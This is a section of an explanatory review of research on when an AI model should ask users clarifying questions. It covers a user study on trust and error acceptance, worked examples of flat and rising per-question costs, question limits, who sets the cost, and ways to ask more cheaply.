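In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences, each with two possible answers. Everyone then received one correct recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement.

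| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Time spent evaluating it | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Recommendations followed by a request based on preference | 19% | 11% |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

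Only 17% of the people who answered the questions agreed that answering took extra effort. The questions also reduced the need for later corrections. But people checked the recommendations less carefully and accepted more errors, without being aware of it.

People were most likely to accept errors in the parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about. Among people who answered questions, 60% accepted a recommendation with an error in one of those parts, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. For example, someone who needed a lock within a week might say they wanted to install it themselves, and the assistant might then recommend a self-install lock that took two weeks to arrive. Users may have felt the matter was settled, or the recommendation may have looked right because it followed their preference. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

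In daily use, the effect could be larger or smaller. Two-thirds of the recommendations contained an error, which may have made people more suspicious than usual, but their choices also had no real consequences for them. The times in the table leave out time spent answering questions, so they don't show whether asking saved time overall.

Trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the two groups. The researchers had selected questions that people would find relevant, so this result doesn't cover pointless ones. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which good questions helped people search for information and poor ones hindered them, but worse search results don't necessarily mean less trust.

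### How the charge changes the number of questions

An assistant that weighs a question's value against the burden of answering it needs a rule for setting the penalty. Dong and colleagues subtract the same amount for every question. The REVOIR experiments instead penalized messages over a word limit. The penalty can also rise, so that each question increases the penalty for the next one.

Suppose an assistant booking a trip doesn't know five details, and learning one doesn't change the value of learning another. The flat charge is 0.5 per question. The rising charge follows Cheng's formula with a base charge of 0.5, for a person of average willingness who is neither relaxed nor busy and is asked all the questions in quick succession.

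| Detail | Value of asking | Flat charge | Rising charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hotel area | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Room type | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Luggage | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Seat | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

With the flat charge, the assistant should ask all five questions, for a net gain of 6.1. With the rising charge, it should stop after three, for a net gain of 3.8, because asking all five would reduce the gain to 1.1. The order of the questions now matters too, because an assistant that asked about the seat first might stop before asking about the flight time.

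Waiting can make another question worthwhile. If earlier questions lose a tenth of their weight in each time unit, the penalty for asking the luggage question falls from 2.0 to 0.92 after 12 units. Asking it then brings a small gain if the penalty for the delay is less than 0.08.

When the charge rises with each question, a question asked during one task also raises the charge for questions in the next. The question about the room brings a net gain of only 0.3 but adds 0.5 to the charge for whatever the assistant asks immediately afterwards. If the principal is about to make another request that needs a question, the assistant should guess the room type instead of asking. An assistant that considers only the current question would ask anyway, because the net gain is positive.

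A fixed limit on questions is an extreme form of a penalty that rises as the assistant asks more questions. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues tested limits of one to three questions with eight language models on customer-service tasks. Compared with unlimited questions, the limits reduced the demand on the user's attention by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the task reward.

Telling the models to ask sparingly lowered the attention cost from 29.5 to 24.9 on a 100-point scale, while the limits lowered it to 13.7 on average. A rule adapted from the method of Dong and colleagues didn't lower it (30.7). That may be because the adapted rule compared a question's information gain, not its value, with a threshold.

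### Who should set the charge

Most of the penalties for asking a question in these experiments are assumed, and most of the people answering are simulated. This is true of the experiments by Dong and colleagues and by Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues. The latter group fixed the weights in their formula in advance and used GPT-5.5 to play the user, although people later checked the resulting scores. Tsvilodub and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues studied real participants but did not vary the penalty. The results can therefore show which method does best at a given penalty, but not what penalty is right for a particular person.

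One answer is to let users decide. LookOut had default values, but users could change them or directly set the probabilities at which it would ask or act. But people may not know in advance how much questions will bother them. A user who says questions are fine may change their mind after the tenth one. Hui and Boutilier, in *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, point out that most elicitation methods ask people to predict how they would feel in an imagined situation, instead of letting them experience it.

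Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues calculate the value of a user's attention at which two assistants are equally good, so they don't have to choose one value for everybody. For example, if the quieter assistant scores four points less but saves two units of attention, users who value a unit at more than two points should prefer it.

A wrong guess may hurt someone other than the person who answers the questions. In a hospital, a needless question interrupts a doctor, while a bad decision made without asking harms a patient. If doctors alone decided how heavily to penalize the system for asking, it might ask too little. If the hospital set the penalty with only patients in mind, doctors could spend their day answering questions the system could have settled itself.

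Basing the cost of a question on willingness can also be unfair to helpful people. Suppose a system using Cheng's values has several medium questions to ask in quick succession, and two equally qualified colleagues, neither relaxed nor busy, could answer them. The first question would cost 5 with the willing colleague and 20 with the unwilling one. The willing colleague would get four questions before the unwilling one got any.

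### Cheaper ways to ask

An assistant can interrupt less often by grouping its questions. If each notification adds 2 units of burden and each answer adds 1, three separate questions add 9 units and a group of three adds 5. But a group is harder to read, and Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues rate a question lower when it bundles several requests. Grouping also prevents the assistant from using one answer to choose the next question. For example, it can't sensibly ask about hotel areas in Lisbon until it knows that the principal is going there and not to Oslo.

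Multiple choice saves the person from writing an answer, as long as the list includes what they want. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, each option came with one benefit and one drawback, so people could compare the options without knowing much about locks or apartments.

A stated default, such as "I'll book an aisle seat unless you'd prefer the window", requires no reply if it is right. LookOut similarly filled in an appointment for the user to edit. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. A default works less well when silence could mean the person hasn't read the message. It also relies on people to check it, and Zheng and colleagues found that people checked less after answering questions.

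An assistant can also avoid asking unnecessary questions. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues had a model review each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers and the facts it had found. The review blocked questions whose answers were already in the record or easy to look up, and rewrote useful but poorly targeted ones. With the same limits on the number of questions, this reduced the demand on the user's attention by another 13% with little loss of reward. Without the record, the review lowered both the reward and the value of the questions for the same demand on the user's attention.
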